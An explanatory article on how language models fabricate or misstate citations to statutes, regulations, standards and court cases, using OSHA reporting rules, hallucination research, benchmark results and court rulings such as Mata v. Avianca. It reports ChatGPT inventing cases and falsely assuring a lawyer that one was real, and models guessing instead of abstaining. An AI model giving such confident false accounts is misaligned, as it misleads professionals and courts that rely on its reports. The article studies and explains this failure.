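# AI Fabrication of Statutes, Codes and Technical Standards in Regulated Professional Work

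## What professionals cite and how a citation can be false

In regulated professions, people support what they write by citing an authority, such as a statute, regulation, court decision, code or technical standard. The citation tells readers where to find the text so they can check it. Many lawyers, compliance officers and engineers now draft with large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their drafts sometimes cite laws that do not exist, or cite real laws for claims that the text does not support. In an early court example, the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

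How hard such an error is to catch depends on the kind of authority, how its publisher numbers it and how often it changes. US federal workplace-safety law is a convenient example because one agency's rules involve every layer of authority that a professional is likely to cite.

### The layers of authority

Each section of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a statute Congress passed in 1970, has two numbers. "Section 8" of the Act and "29 U.S.C. § 657" refer to the same text, the second by its place in title 29 of the United States Code, which arranges federal statutes by subject. Congress amends or repeals a statute by passing another one. For instance, Public Law 105-198 added subsection (h) to section 8 in 1998, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping*.

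Statutes often leave the details to an agency. In § 657(c)(2), Congress directs the Secretary of Labor to issue regulations on recording and reporting work-related deaths, injuries and illnesses, but sets no deadline for a report. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that writes and enforces these regulations, set the deadline in 29 CFR 1904.39(a), which means title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part 1904, section 1904.39, paragraph (a). A numbered unit like this in a statute, regulation or standard is called a provision.

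An agency changes a regulation by publishing a final rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. In the Federal Register (1994), OSHA cut the reporting deadline from 48 hours to eight and lowered the threshold for reporting an accident from five hospitalized employees to three. In the Federal Register (2014), it kept the eight-hour deadline for deaths but gave employers 24 hours to report any employee's hospitalization, amputation or loss of an eye. That version took effect on January 1, 2015, with the section number unchanged.

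Courts interpret statutes and regulations, and sometimes annul regulations. After a refinery fire, OSHA cited Exxon for declining to record an employee's post-traumatic stress disorder as a work-related illness. In *Exxon Mobil Corporation v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, Judge Wilson (2026) concluded for the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals that "illnesses" in § 657(c)(2) means only physical illnesses. The court set aside a $691 penalty and vacated (annulled) the paragraph on mental illness, 29 CFR 1904.5(b)(2)(ix). In September 2026 the Secretary of Labor asked the court to withdraw only the annulment, according to an update in the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* (2026). Anyone who cites that paragraph therefore needs to know the date as well as the paragraph number.

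A new decision has a docket number, here No. 25-60108. Once a publisher prints the decision in a reporter, a series of volumes of decisions, lawyers cite the volume and first page. For example, 995 F.2d 348 refers to the decision that starts on page 348 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter, second series. A further page number, called a pinpoint citation, gives the exact page being cited.

Private organizations write the remaining layers. A technical standard is a document of requirements or test methods, such as Z89.1, the American standard for industrial helmets. In its full designation, ANSI/ISEA Z89.1-2014 (R2019), the letters stand for the American National Standards Institute and the International Safety Equipment Association, 2014 is the edition, and R2019 means that the standard was reviewed and reaffirmed in 2019. ISEA announced in *ANSI is Seeking Public Review of Head Protection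 Standard Revision* that the next edition is on its way. A code, such as the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), is a larger body of such rules written for governments to adopt as law. Neither a code nor a standard binds anyone until a law or a contract adopts it. The publishers sell most of them, so the text is harder to obtain than a statute's.

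### Incorporation by reference

An agency usually gives a standard legal force by naming it in a regulation rather than reprinting it, a practice lawyers call incorporation by reference. The named text then binds employers as if the agency had written it out. Under the federal procedure in the eCFR, the government's online version of the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency must give the publication's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. The edition matters most because incorporation covers only the one that the Director of the Federal Register approved. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) states, "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included."

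OSHA lists the documents it has adopted in *Incorporation by reference* (29 CFR 1910.6). To enforce an edition that is not on the list, the agency must first publish a document in the Federal Register. Only the mandatory parts of a standard, those with "shall" or similar wording, become law.

The newest edition is therefore often not the legal one. Under the eCFR's *Head protection* (2026), a work helmet must comply with the 2009, 2003 or 1997 edition of Z89.1, but the most recent edition in the publisher's catalog is ANSI's *American National Standard for Industrial Head Protection* (2014). An engineer who cites the 2014 edition as the federal requirement has made a mistake, though the employer may still be in compliance, since OSHA also accepts helmets that the employer can show to be at least as effective. For eye protection, OSHA's general rule cites the 2010, 2003 and 1989 editions of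 Z87.1, its rule for pulp and paper mills cites the 1968 edition, and ISEA has since released a 2025 edition. "Z87.1" without a year therefore does not identify a legal requirement. The same is true of the ASME code, because OSHA lists Section VIII in editions from 1949 to 1969, each tied to different provisions.

### How a language model writes a citation

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers train the model by adjusting its numerical parameters until it predicts well which token comes next in a huge body of text. When a user asks for a reporting deadline and its source, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. This process produces "29 CFR 1904.39" in the same way as any other phrase. The most likely digits are usually right for a provision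 that thousands of documents mention, but for an obscure provision the model can produce a correctly formatted citation that is wrong, and no step in the process checks it against the law.

In retrieval, a search program selects the passages that best match the question from a collection of documents and gives them to the model with the question. LEX Chat, a Ukrainian legal service described in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026), fetches court decisions and legislation this way. The model can then copy the number and wording from the passage. But it still generates its answer token by token, so it can misstate the passage, and the search may have returned the wrong passage or an old version of the right one.

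### The kinds of false citation

Errors are easier to see beside a correct citation, such as this one: "An employer must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours. 29 CFR 1904.39(a)(1)." It matches the text in the eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* (2026), current to July 16, 2026. The eCFR is a continuously updated government site, but the printed Code remains the official legal edition. The table below changes one part of the example at a time. The section numbers and headings come from the eCFR's *Recording and Reporting Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (2026).

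| Error | Altered citation | What is wrong | Does a number lookup expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent authority | Death, eight hours: 29 CFR 5904.39 | Title 29 stops at part 4999 | Yes |
| Real authority, non-existent provision | Death, eight hours: 29 CFR 1904.52 | Part 1904 ends at 1904.46 | Yes |
| Name and number do not match | 29 CFR 1904.40, "Reporting fatalities" | Section 1904.40 is on giving records to government representatives | Only if someone compares the heading |
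| Wrong pinpoint | Death, eight hours: 29 CFR 1904.39(a)(2) | Paragraph (a)(2) is on hospitalizations, amputations and eye loss | No |
| Altered quotation | "you must disclose the fatality," 29 CFR 1904.39(a)(1) | The official word is "report" | No |
| Misrepresentation | Death, 24 hours: 29 CFR 1904.39(a)(1) | The limit is eight hours | No |
| Outdated citation | Hospitalization of three or more employees, eight hours: 29 CFR 1904.39(a) | OSHA replaced this rule from January 1, 2015 | No |
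| Wrong jurisdiction | 29 CFR 1904.39(a)(1), for a private factory in California | California enforces its own rules under a state plan | No |
| Wrong layer | Death, eight hours: 29 U.S.C. § 657(c)(2) | Congress set no deadline in the statute | No |

Only the citations to part 5904 and section 1904.52 are fabrications in the strict sense. An existence check catches these by searching for the cited authority and provision in a registry, meaning an official or comprehensive collection. Most of the other errors need a support check, in which a person or a program reads the cited text and decides whether it supports the claim. An altered quotation falls between the two, because a program can detect it by comparing the quoted words with the original, without interpreting either.

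The list draws on two earlier ones. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified five types of error in American court filings: the non-existent citation, the mismatched name, the wrong pinpoint, the altered quotation and the misrepresented content. Their example of a mismatched name is "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The decision at that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so a clerk who checks only that the page exists will miss the error. Ovcharov studied citations to Ukrainian statutes and lists provisions in repealed versions and rules from the wrong legal system as separate errors. Both matter a good deal for regulations and standards, where the number often stays the same when the content changes.

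Outdated text also stays online. OSHA (2019), a page on the agency's own website, gives the three-employee rule under the number 1904.39. Someone who checked the outdated citation against that page would find that the number, the wording and the agency's name all matched. To catch the error, they would need to compare a dated version of the text with the date of the accident.

An error about jurisdiction may not be visible in the text, because a citation can match its claim perfectly and still not apply to the employer. This situation is not rare, since federal OSHA covers only about half of American workers, according to an agency estimate reported in AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026). The same problem arises with court decisions. The Fifth Circuit's reading of "illnesses" is binding precedent in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so a brief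 in Ohio that calls it binding is wrong. Yet the court also annulled the regulation, which Beveridge & Diamond expect to have practical effect nationwide. A checker that only compared the court's name with the client's location would catch the error about precedent but miss the annulment's expected effect outside those states.

Misrepresentation can also be subtler than a wrong number of hours. Suppose a memo states that a trucking company must report every driver's death on a public highway, and cites 1904.39(a)(1). That paragraph alone supports the claim, but paragraph (b)(3) exempts motor vehicle accidents on public streets and highways outside construction work zones, and paragraph (b)(6) requires a report only if the death occurs within thirty days of the incident. The memo would still pass a support check that covered only the cited paragraph.

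The wrong-layer error can mislead a lawyer even though the statute is real and on the right subject. A lawyer who believes that Congress fixed the eight hours will also believe that only Congress can change them. But OSHA has rewritten the rule by itself, and in the Exxon case a court removed a neighboring regulation while the statute stayed the same.

When a lookup fails, the citation may be invented, or the provision may have been deleted. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), for example, Part 1904 skips from 1904.11 to 1904.13, and the numbers from 1904.13 to 1904.28 are marked only "[Reserved]". A citation to 1904.12 could be an invention or could refer to a section that has since been deleted. Ovcharov found a similar case among the Ukrainian citations, where an article number fell inside its code's range but appeared in no edition of the registry, and could not tell whether the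 model had made it up or the legislature had repealed it.

### Recall, precision and false positives

Checkers also make errors, and three figures describe them. Suppose a safety report contains 100 citations, 10 of them bad, and a checker flags 12, of which 8 are bad and 4 are good. Its recall, the share of bad citations it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent, so two bad citations stay in the report. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 8 out of 12, or about 67 percent. Its false positive rate, the share of good citations it wrongly flags, is 4 out of 90, or about 4 percent.

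Authors use these terms differently. Ovcharov gives a "false-positive rate of 100%" for a check that flagged 54 citations, all to real articles. By the definitions above, that is a precision of zero. The false positive rate is the share of all good citations that the check flagged, which was much lower.

Precision also depends on how common bad citations are. If the same checker reviews 1,000 citations of which only 20 are bad, it catches 16 of those but also flags about 44 of the 980 good ones. Its precision drops to 27 percent, and someone has to review about 60 flags to find 16 errors.

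Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, as a checker with access to search tools, and measured a recall of 84.4 percent and an F1 score of 55.0 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so if both figures cover the same citations, precision was about 41 percent, meaning most of the flags were wrong. Roughly a quarter of the citations in the test were bad because the researchers had planted errors. A careful firm's documents would presumably contain a far smaller share, which would make precision even lower. Recall also varied widely by type of error. GPT-5 caught 95.2 percent of the altered quotations and 83.2 percent of the misrepresentations, but only 52.8 percent of the wrong pinpoints, in part because page numbers were hard to find in the sources it could search.

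## Why language models invent provisions, and how often they do it from memory

Language models get citations wrong mostly because the form of a citation is easier to learn than its content. The form follows a few rules that recur throughout the training text, so a model learns it early and rarely breaks it. But no such rule determines which section contains a given requirement. Nobody could have predicted from the numbering that OSHA would put the deadline for reporting a death in section 1904.39 rather than 1904.38. A model has to learn each such link from the training text, where an obscure provision may appear once or not at all.

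### Why clean training data still produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain this mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. "Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood in a model's output, whether a fabrication or a misrepresentation. Their main theorem concerns the base model, the model produced by pretraining, which is the initial training on a huge body of text. They show that errors appear even if this text contains no false statements.

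Take every plausible string that a model could write and divide the strings into valid ones and errors. Let V be the number of valid strings and E the number of errors. In generation, the model writes a string, and its error rate is the probability that the string is an error. Kalai and colleagues compare this with a task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier sees a string and has to label it. Half of the strings come from the training text and are valid, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it gives every string a probability. It labels a string valid if that probability is above 1/E, and an error otherwise. The two error rates then obey this inequality:

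generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If the classifier accepts a tenth of all errors, each of those errors has a probability above 1/E, so the model writes one of them at least a tenth of the time. If it rejects valid strings that make up a tenth of the training text, those strings are below the threshold. The strings below the threshold have about the same total share in the model's output as in the training text, and δ (delta) is the difference between the two shares. Valid strings can account for at most V/E of the output share, because each of the V valid strings below the threshold would have a probability of 1/E or less, and errors make up the rest. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake affects only one half of the classifier's test.

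The two corrections are usually small. V/E is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as they do for birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong, and for section numbers. A large δ would mean that the model is poorly calibrated, meaning its probabilities do not match the frequencies in the text. Pretraining tends to remove this mismatch, because scaling some of the probabilities up or down would lower the training loss. The bound therefore depends mainly on the classification error. If the model is no better than a coin toss at separating the right section number from the wrong ones, that error is one half, and the inequality implies that nearly all of its generated answers will be wrong.

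This also explains why models seldom misspell words. A classifier can learn the patterns in spelling, so its classification error is low and the bound permits a low generation error. But there is hardly any pattern in which number goes with which rule.

### Facts that occur once

To estimate how many facts a model will get wrong, Kalai and colleagues used a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appeared only once, many others probably did not appear at all, and the share of one-time items estimates the chance that the next item will be new. They call a question a singleton if it is answered exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples.

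They then considered arbitrary facts, meaning questions whose right answers are random and independent, so that no answer helps to predict another. With a probability of at least 99 percent, any training method produces a model for which

generation error ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Suppose a training set has 100 million examples about legal provisions, 20 percent of them singletons, and each question has 999 possible wrong section numbers. The second term is then 0.2 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so a calibrated base model gets at least 18 percent of such questions wrong. The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues proved that an efficient method exists whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate.

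That percentage holds for questions drawn in the same proportions as the training data. A compliance officer who asks mainly about obscure provisions should expect a worse percentage.

Real provisions fit the theorem only roughly. The error rate is lowered by two things: many websites copy the same official text, so even a section that nobody discusses may appear several times in the training data, and neighboring sections tend to cover related subjects, which makes their contents a little easier to guess. But the theorem also assumes clean data, and real training text contains mistakes and superseded law, such as the old three-employee reporting rule on OSHA's own website. A model can reproduce such text accurately and still give an outdated citation.

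The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a fixed list of questions and answers and replied "I don't know" to everything else. It would be a badly calibrated language model, but a user looking for a section number might well prefer it.

### Why models guess instead of abstaining

After pretraining, developers train the model further to give useful and truthful answers. This could teach it to abstain, meaning to state that it does not know or that no such provision exists. According to Kalai and colleagues, the usual way of scoring models discourages abstaining. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average even when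 p is 1 percent.

On a hypothetical test of 100 questions about section numbers, a model that answers 60 correctly and abstains on the other 40 scores 60. A second model that gives the same 60 correct answers, guesses on the rest and gets 4 of them right scores 64, although it has also produced 36 false citations.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for errors, together with an instruction to answer only if the chance of being right is above some threshold t. A wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" still earns zero. The expected score of a guess is then

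p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The table gives this score for three levels of confidence.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 3, the cautious model in the imagined test would still score 60, and the guessing model would drop to −44.

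Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. They want these mainstream benchmarks to penalize wrong answers, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence. They also want the confidence threshold for answering stated in each question, since otherwise nobody can say how cautious a model should be.

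A separate test of this sort, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), takes points off for wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, and its prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, according to *Beyond Confidence* (2026). Only three models scored above zero when the test came out in November 2025, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. Inviting the models of that time to abstain was evidently not enough to prevent many wrong answers.

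It is harder to establish how much benchmark scoring shapes a model's behavior. A score changes a model only if developers train on it or use it to choose between versions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes how training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, can shape a model directly. When developers use these problems for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model toward answers that earn a reward, a response without a matching number earns nothing, so abstaining earns nothing either. For benchmarks used only for public rankings, the argument rests on developers' incentives, and Kalai and colleagues report no experiment measuring the effect.

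The tendency to guess shows up in legal tests. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), on Saudi and European data-protection law, uses trap questions to which the right answer is that no provision exists. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), Demir removed the right answer from some questions in CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test. Each CaseHOLD item is a passage from a court opinion that cites another case, and the model has to choose what the cited case held. Demir added the option "none of the listed holdings" to all 5,314 items. In 1,670 of them, he also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that "none" became the right choice.

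The six generative models in the study still picked a holding for between 37.8 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 85.6 percent (GPT-4o-mini) of those items. These were mostly small, cheap models running at their lowest reasoning setting, so the figures may not apply to the strongest models. The task also supplies the candidate holdings, so it measures how readily a model answers, not how well it recalls case law.

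Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong holding in only 30.1 percent of the altered items. But it also chose "none" in 26.2 percent of the items that did contain the right holding, compared with less than 8 percent for every generative model. Demir considers this kind of error acceptable for legal work, since an unnecessary abstention means one more lookup for a lawyer, while a wrong citation may end up in a filing.

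### Case citations from eight generations of ChatGPT

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), an early study of legal hallucination, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked models about federal court cases. Hallucination rates ranged from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026).

Drafting a document is a different task, because the model can select which cases to cite. Liu and colleagues, the Princeton team that tested GPT-5 as a citation checker, also measured how often models invent cases while drafting. They collected court filings that contained AI-generated false citations and reconstructed prompts that could have produced them. In one prompt, they listed a plaintiff's circumstances and asked for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation to deny a fee waiver, with citations to relevant cases. They ran the same 92 prompts on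 eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial one.

GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25 percent of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. The difference between those last two models is unlikely to be due to sampling chance (p = 0.001).

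Liu and colleagues counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case exists or if the case name does not match the volume and page given. They did not count real cases cited for points they do not support, so the true share of bad citations is higher. All eight models were defaults for free ChatGPT users at the time, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson limit their conclusion in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* to free and low-cost models. Their account of the experiment does not mention web search, so the rates probably reflect memory, though search may have been on for some models.

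The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. The cases GPT-3.5 cited were mostly landmarks, with a median of more than 500 citations in other documents. For GPT-4o models, the median fell as low as 105. Little-known cases may make for better arguments because they can fit a client's facts more closely, but a clerk is less likely to recognize them and may have more trouble finding them. The GPT-4o models drew on the most varied set of cases and still had the lowest hallucination rate, so obscurity does not explain why GPT-5.1 did worse.

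The number of citations in a draft matters as much as the error rate. If each model answered each prompt once, the experiment produced 736 drafts with about 11 citations each. If errors are also independent, 53 percent of such drafts would contain at least one false citation at GPT-5.1's rate, compared with 13 percent at the best GPT-4o rate. Doubling the citations to 22 would raise that 13 percent to 24 percent, even if the model were just as accurate, and would double the number of cases to check.

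*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gave some models newer than GPT-5.1 a harder test, using conversations of several turns on subjects chosen to provoke hallucination. On legal cases, the hallucination rate was 46.4 percent for GPT-5.2, 44.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 46.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at length before answering had a rate of 33.5 percent. Given the test's design, such rates should not be expected in ordinary drafting. The earlier GPT-5 had a rate of 52.8 percent on the same cases, so the rise that Liu and colleagues found between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is not a steady trend.

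### Statutes: real provisions in the wrong place

Invented provisions are the smaller part of the problem with statutes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions that law students and a legal team had written and experts had reviewed. The models had no internet access or other tools. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, to zero, so the errors did not come from randomly picking a worse token over a better one.

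The models' answers to a subset of 350 questions contained 5,140 citations to numbered legal sources. Of these, 53.2 percent were correct, 45.2 percent (roughly 2,300) cited a real source that did not support the claim, and 1.6 percent (roughly 80) cited a source that does not exist. A perfect check for whether each source exists would have caught only the fabricated ones, about 3 percent of the incorrect citations.

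Accuracy varied widely between models. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, cited correctly 90.3 percent of the time, while Nvidia's Nemotron 49B did so only 23.1 percent of the time. Fabrication was most common in weak models, at 5.8 percent for Amazon's Nova Lite and 4.9 percent for Nemotron.

GPT-5.4 also classified the citations, including those in its own answers, which raises the obvious suspicion that it favored itself. To test the grading, a legal expert and two students scored a sample of the answers without seeing the model's verdicts, and the students looked up each cited norm. They agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91 percent of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation, and it had not flagged any answer whose citations they considered sound. GPT-5.4 graded overall legal quality more harshly than the humans did, especially for its own answers. Self-preference is therefore unlikely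 to explain its high score.

Numbering probably explains much of the gap between misrepresentation and fabrication. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal AI systems, gives "Article 1300" of a civil code with 1,260 articles as an example of an invented provision. Any wrong guess from 1 to 1,260 would still match a real article. A court decision has a name, a volume and a page that all have to match, so a guessed combination will almost never belong to a real case. A model with poor recall therefore tends to misrepresent statutes but fabricate cases. This makes a low fabrication rate for statutes weak evidence of accuracy. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, the best models almost never invented a section from memory, but they could still have cited the wrong one.

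Results from Japan fit this account. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator reviewed answers from several models, including OpenAI's o3, and marked 66.9 percent of the mentions of precedents as hallucinated, compared with 14.8 percent of the mentions of laws. The models cited authorities least often in criminal procedure, where they also had the highest hallucination rate, at 41.4 percent of mentions. Thin coverage of the subject in the training text could explain this, though the study did not measure coverage.

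The Colombian results also show that the models struggled to recall exact facts. Seven of the ten hardest free-text questions required only a name or a number. For three, the answer was the judge who wrote a particular ruling, and for four, it was the article of a 2022 law on conciliation that covers a given point. One of the rulings is from 2025, probably too late for the training data of several models, but the models also did badly on a ruling from 2003. They scored much better when explaining the difference between two legal concepts, a subject on which textbooks and judgments repeat the same points in many different words.

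A reader cannot spot these errors from the quality of the writing. Across 11,055 free-text answers, the rank correlation between how directly an answer addressed the question and how correct it was was only 0.08. Taking a majority vote of all 15 models did not help either. The vote was right on 84.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so a second chatbot that confirms a section number from memory may be repeating the first one's mistake.

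## Invented authorities in court filings and expert reports

Courts have published the most detailed accounts of what happens when a professional relies on a false citation. A judge who finds one in a brief can order the lawyer to explain it under oath, and the ruling that follows often includes the prompts, the lawyer's explanations and the dates.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case because Mata had sued after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit, and they needed legal authority for the argument.

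In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed how the plaintiff's lawyers searched for legal authority. Steven Schwartz did the research. He had about 30 years' experience but had always practiced in state courts, and his firm's account with Fastcase, a legal database, gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and took for a "super search engine". He first told it to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. The reply agreed but cited no cases. He then asked for cases as if they existed, with requests such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT made them up.

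Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not opened any of the cases.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the decisions, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew anything. The court also searched, then ordered LoDuca to produce nine decisions. He got more time by writing that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25 he filed copies or excerpts of eight. The filing did not mention that Schwartz had looked for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find the full text.

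Castel compared these texts with public records. *Varghese* was presented as an Eleventh Circuit opinion, but it carried the docket number of a different case, and the Federal Reporter page cited for it belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of another court. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that nobody called Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010. The text began as a wrongful-death claim and turned into one man's complaint about an overbooked flight. It cited other decisions that do not exist, and several real ones that have nothing to do with the point. Another invented opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent. Many of the invented case names were attached to the volume and page of a real decision.

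Schwartz admitted on May 25 that ChatGPT had generated the cases. By then Castel had issued an order to show cause, a formal demand that a lawyer explain why the court should not punish him. Schwartz submitted screenshots in which he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and ChatGPT had replied that it was and that it was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He gave two conflicting accounts of why he had asked, which Castel counted against him.

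On June 22, 2023, Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two men and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge falsely named as the author of an opinion. Avianca's lawyers had not asked for their fees. Castel said the record "would look quite different" if the two men had admitted what they had done in March or April.

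### The powers of American judges

Castel relied mainly on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a court paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. An invented opinion satisfies neither condition. A lawyer can also violate the rule after filing by continuing to rely on a paper after learning that its citations are false.

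The state of mind a judge must find before imposing sanctions depends on who raises the matter. When the opposing party asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and after that the judge need only find that the citation was objectively unreasonable. When a judge acts without a request, there is no grace period, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, requires subjective bad faith. Sloppy research does not meet this test, but conscious avoidance does, meaning that the lawyer realizes a case very probably does not exist and deliberately avoids finding out. Castel found conscious avoidance by Schwartz because Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it. Castel also treated LoDuca's failure to make any inquiry as bad faith.

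Federal judges also have an inherent power to punish abuse of their proceedings. It does not depend on any written rule, but it again requires bad faith. Castel named it as an alternative basis for sanctions. He declined to use a statute against lawyers who needlessly multiply proceedings, because delay was not among the harms in this case. He also found that the crime of forging a judge's signature did not apply, because the invented opinions had no signature or seal.

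Rule 11 limits a penalty to what is enough to deter repetition. The penalty can range from a reprimand or compulsory training to a fine, and the judge must hold the law firm responsible too unless the circumstances are exceptional. A judge can also refer the lawyer to the disciplinary authorities, whose own sanctions include suspending the lawyer's license.

### Ayinde and the English courts

The leading English judgment, *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (Dame Victoria Sharp, 2025), deals with two cases together. In the first, Ayinde wanted the council to house him while it reviewed its decision on his homelessness claim. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. The reference number on one of them belongs to a case about a charity's property taxes.

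She also misstated a real statute. She pleaded that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, but under the section a council "may" do so. This was arguably a more serious error in substance than the invented cases, because it mattered a great deal to the claim whether Haringey had a duty or a choice. Checking only that each cited authority existed would have caught the five cases but not this error.

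In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, the council's solicitor asked for copies of the cases and received a reply that called the errors "cosmetic". Ritchie (2025), in an earlier judgment in the case, ordered the barrister and the law center that had hired her to pay £2,000 each. This was a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay personally for expenses their conduct caused. An English judge can make such an order for negligence, without finding bad faith.

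The barrister denied using AI, and nobody established where the cases came from. Sharp reasoned that the barrister had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI, making her formal denial untrue, and that both would be contempt of court. Sharp nevertheless decided against contempt proceedings, partly because a summary hearing could not easily settle the facts and partly because the barrister was very junior and her supervisors might share the blame. She referred the barrister to the regulator and warned that this leniency was not a precedent.

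In the second case, a businessman was suing Qatar National Bank for £89.4 million. He and his solicitor put 45 citations before the court, 18 of them to cases that do not exist. The client had done the research himself, partly with public AI tools, and the solicitor had copied it without checking. One invented decision was attributed to the judge hearing the application. Sharp took this as evidence that the solicitor had not known the cases were invented, since a deliberate deception of that kind was bound to fail. She also referred the solicitor to his regulator.

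Sharp's judgment sets out the responses open to an English court, which range from public criticism and costs orders to striking out the case, contempt proceedings and referral to the police. Contempt carries up to two years in prison and requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. Sharp considers public criticism alone too mild in all but exceptional cases. She also rejected a tax tribunal's suggestion that users could reduce the danger by telling the tool not to answer when unsure. The tests in which models kept guessing even when told they could abstain support her view.

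An appendix to the judgment summarizes foreign cases and misstates the penalty in *Mata*. It reads as if Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on each lawyer and another on the firm, three times the actual total. Because the case is real and the citation is correct, a reader would have to open the American order to notice the error.

### How far sanctions have grown

Early responses varied. Sharp recounts that a Texas appeals court that received invented cases in July 2023 chose not to report the lawyer to the state bar. Four months later, a disciplinary judge in Colorado suspended another lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, summarizes the Colorado case and several later ones, all compared with *Mata* below.

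| Case | What the lawyers did about the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, June 2023 | Stood by the cases for ten weeks | $5,000, jointly with the firm |
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, November 2023 | Noticed the problem, kept silent, then blamed an intern | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law | $110,204.38 |
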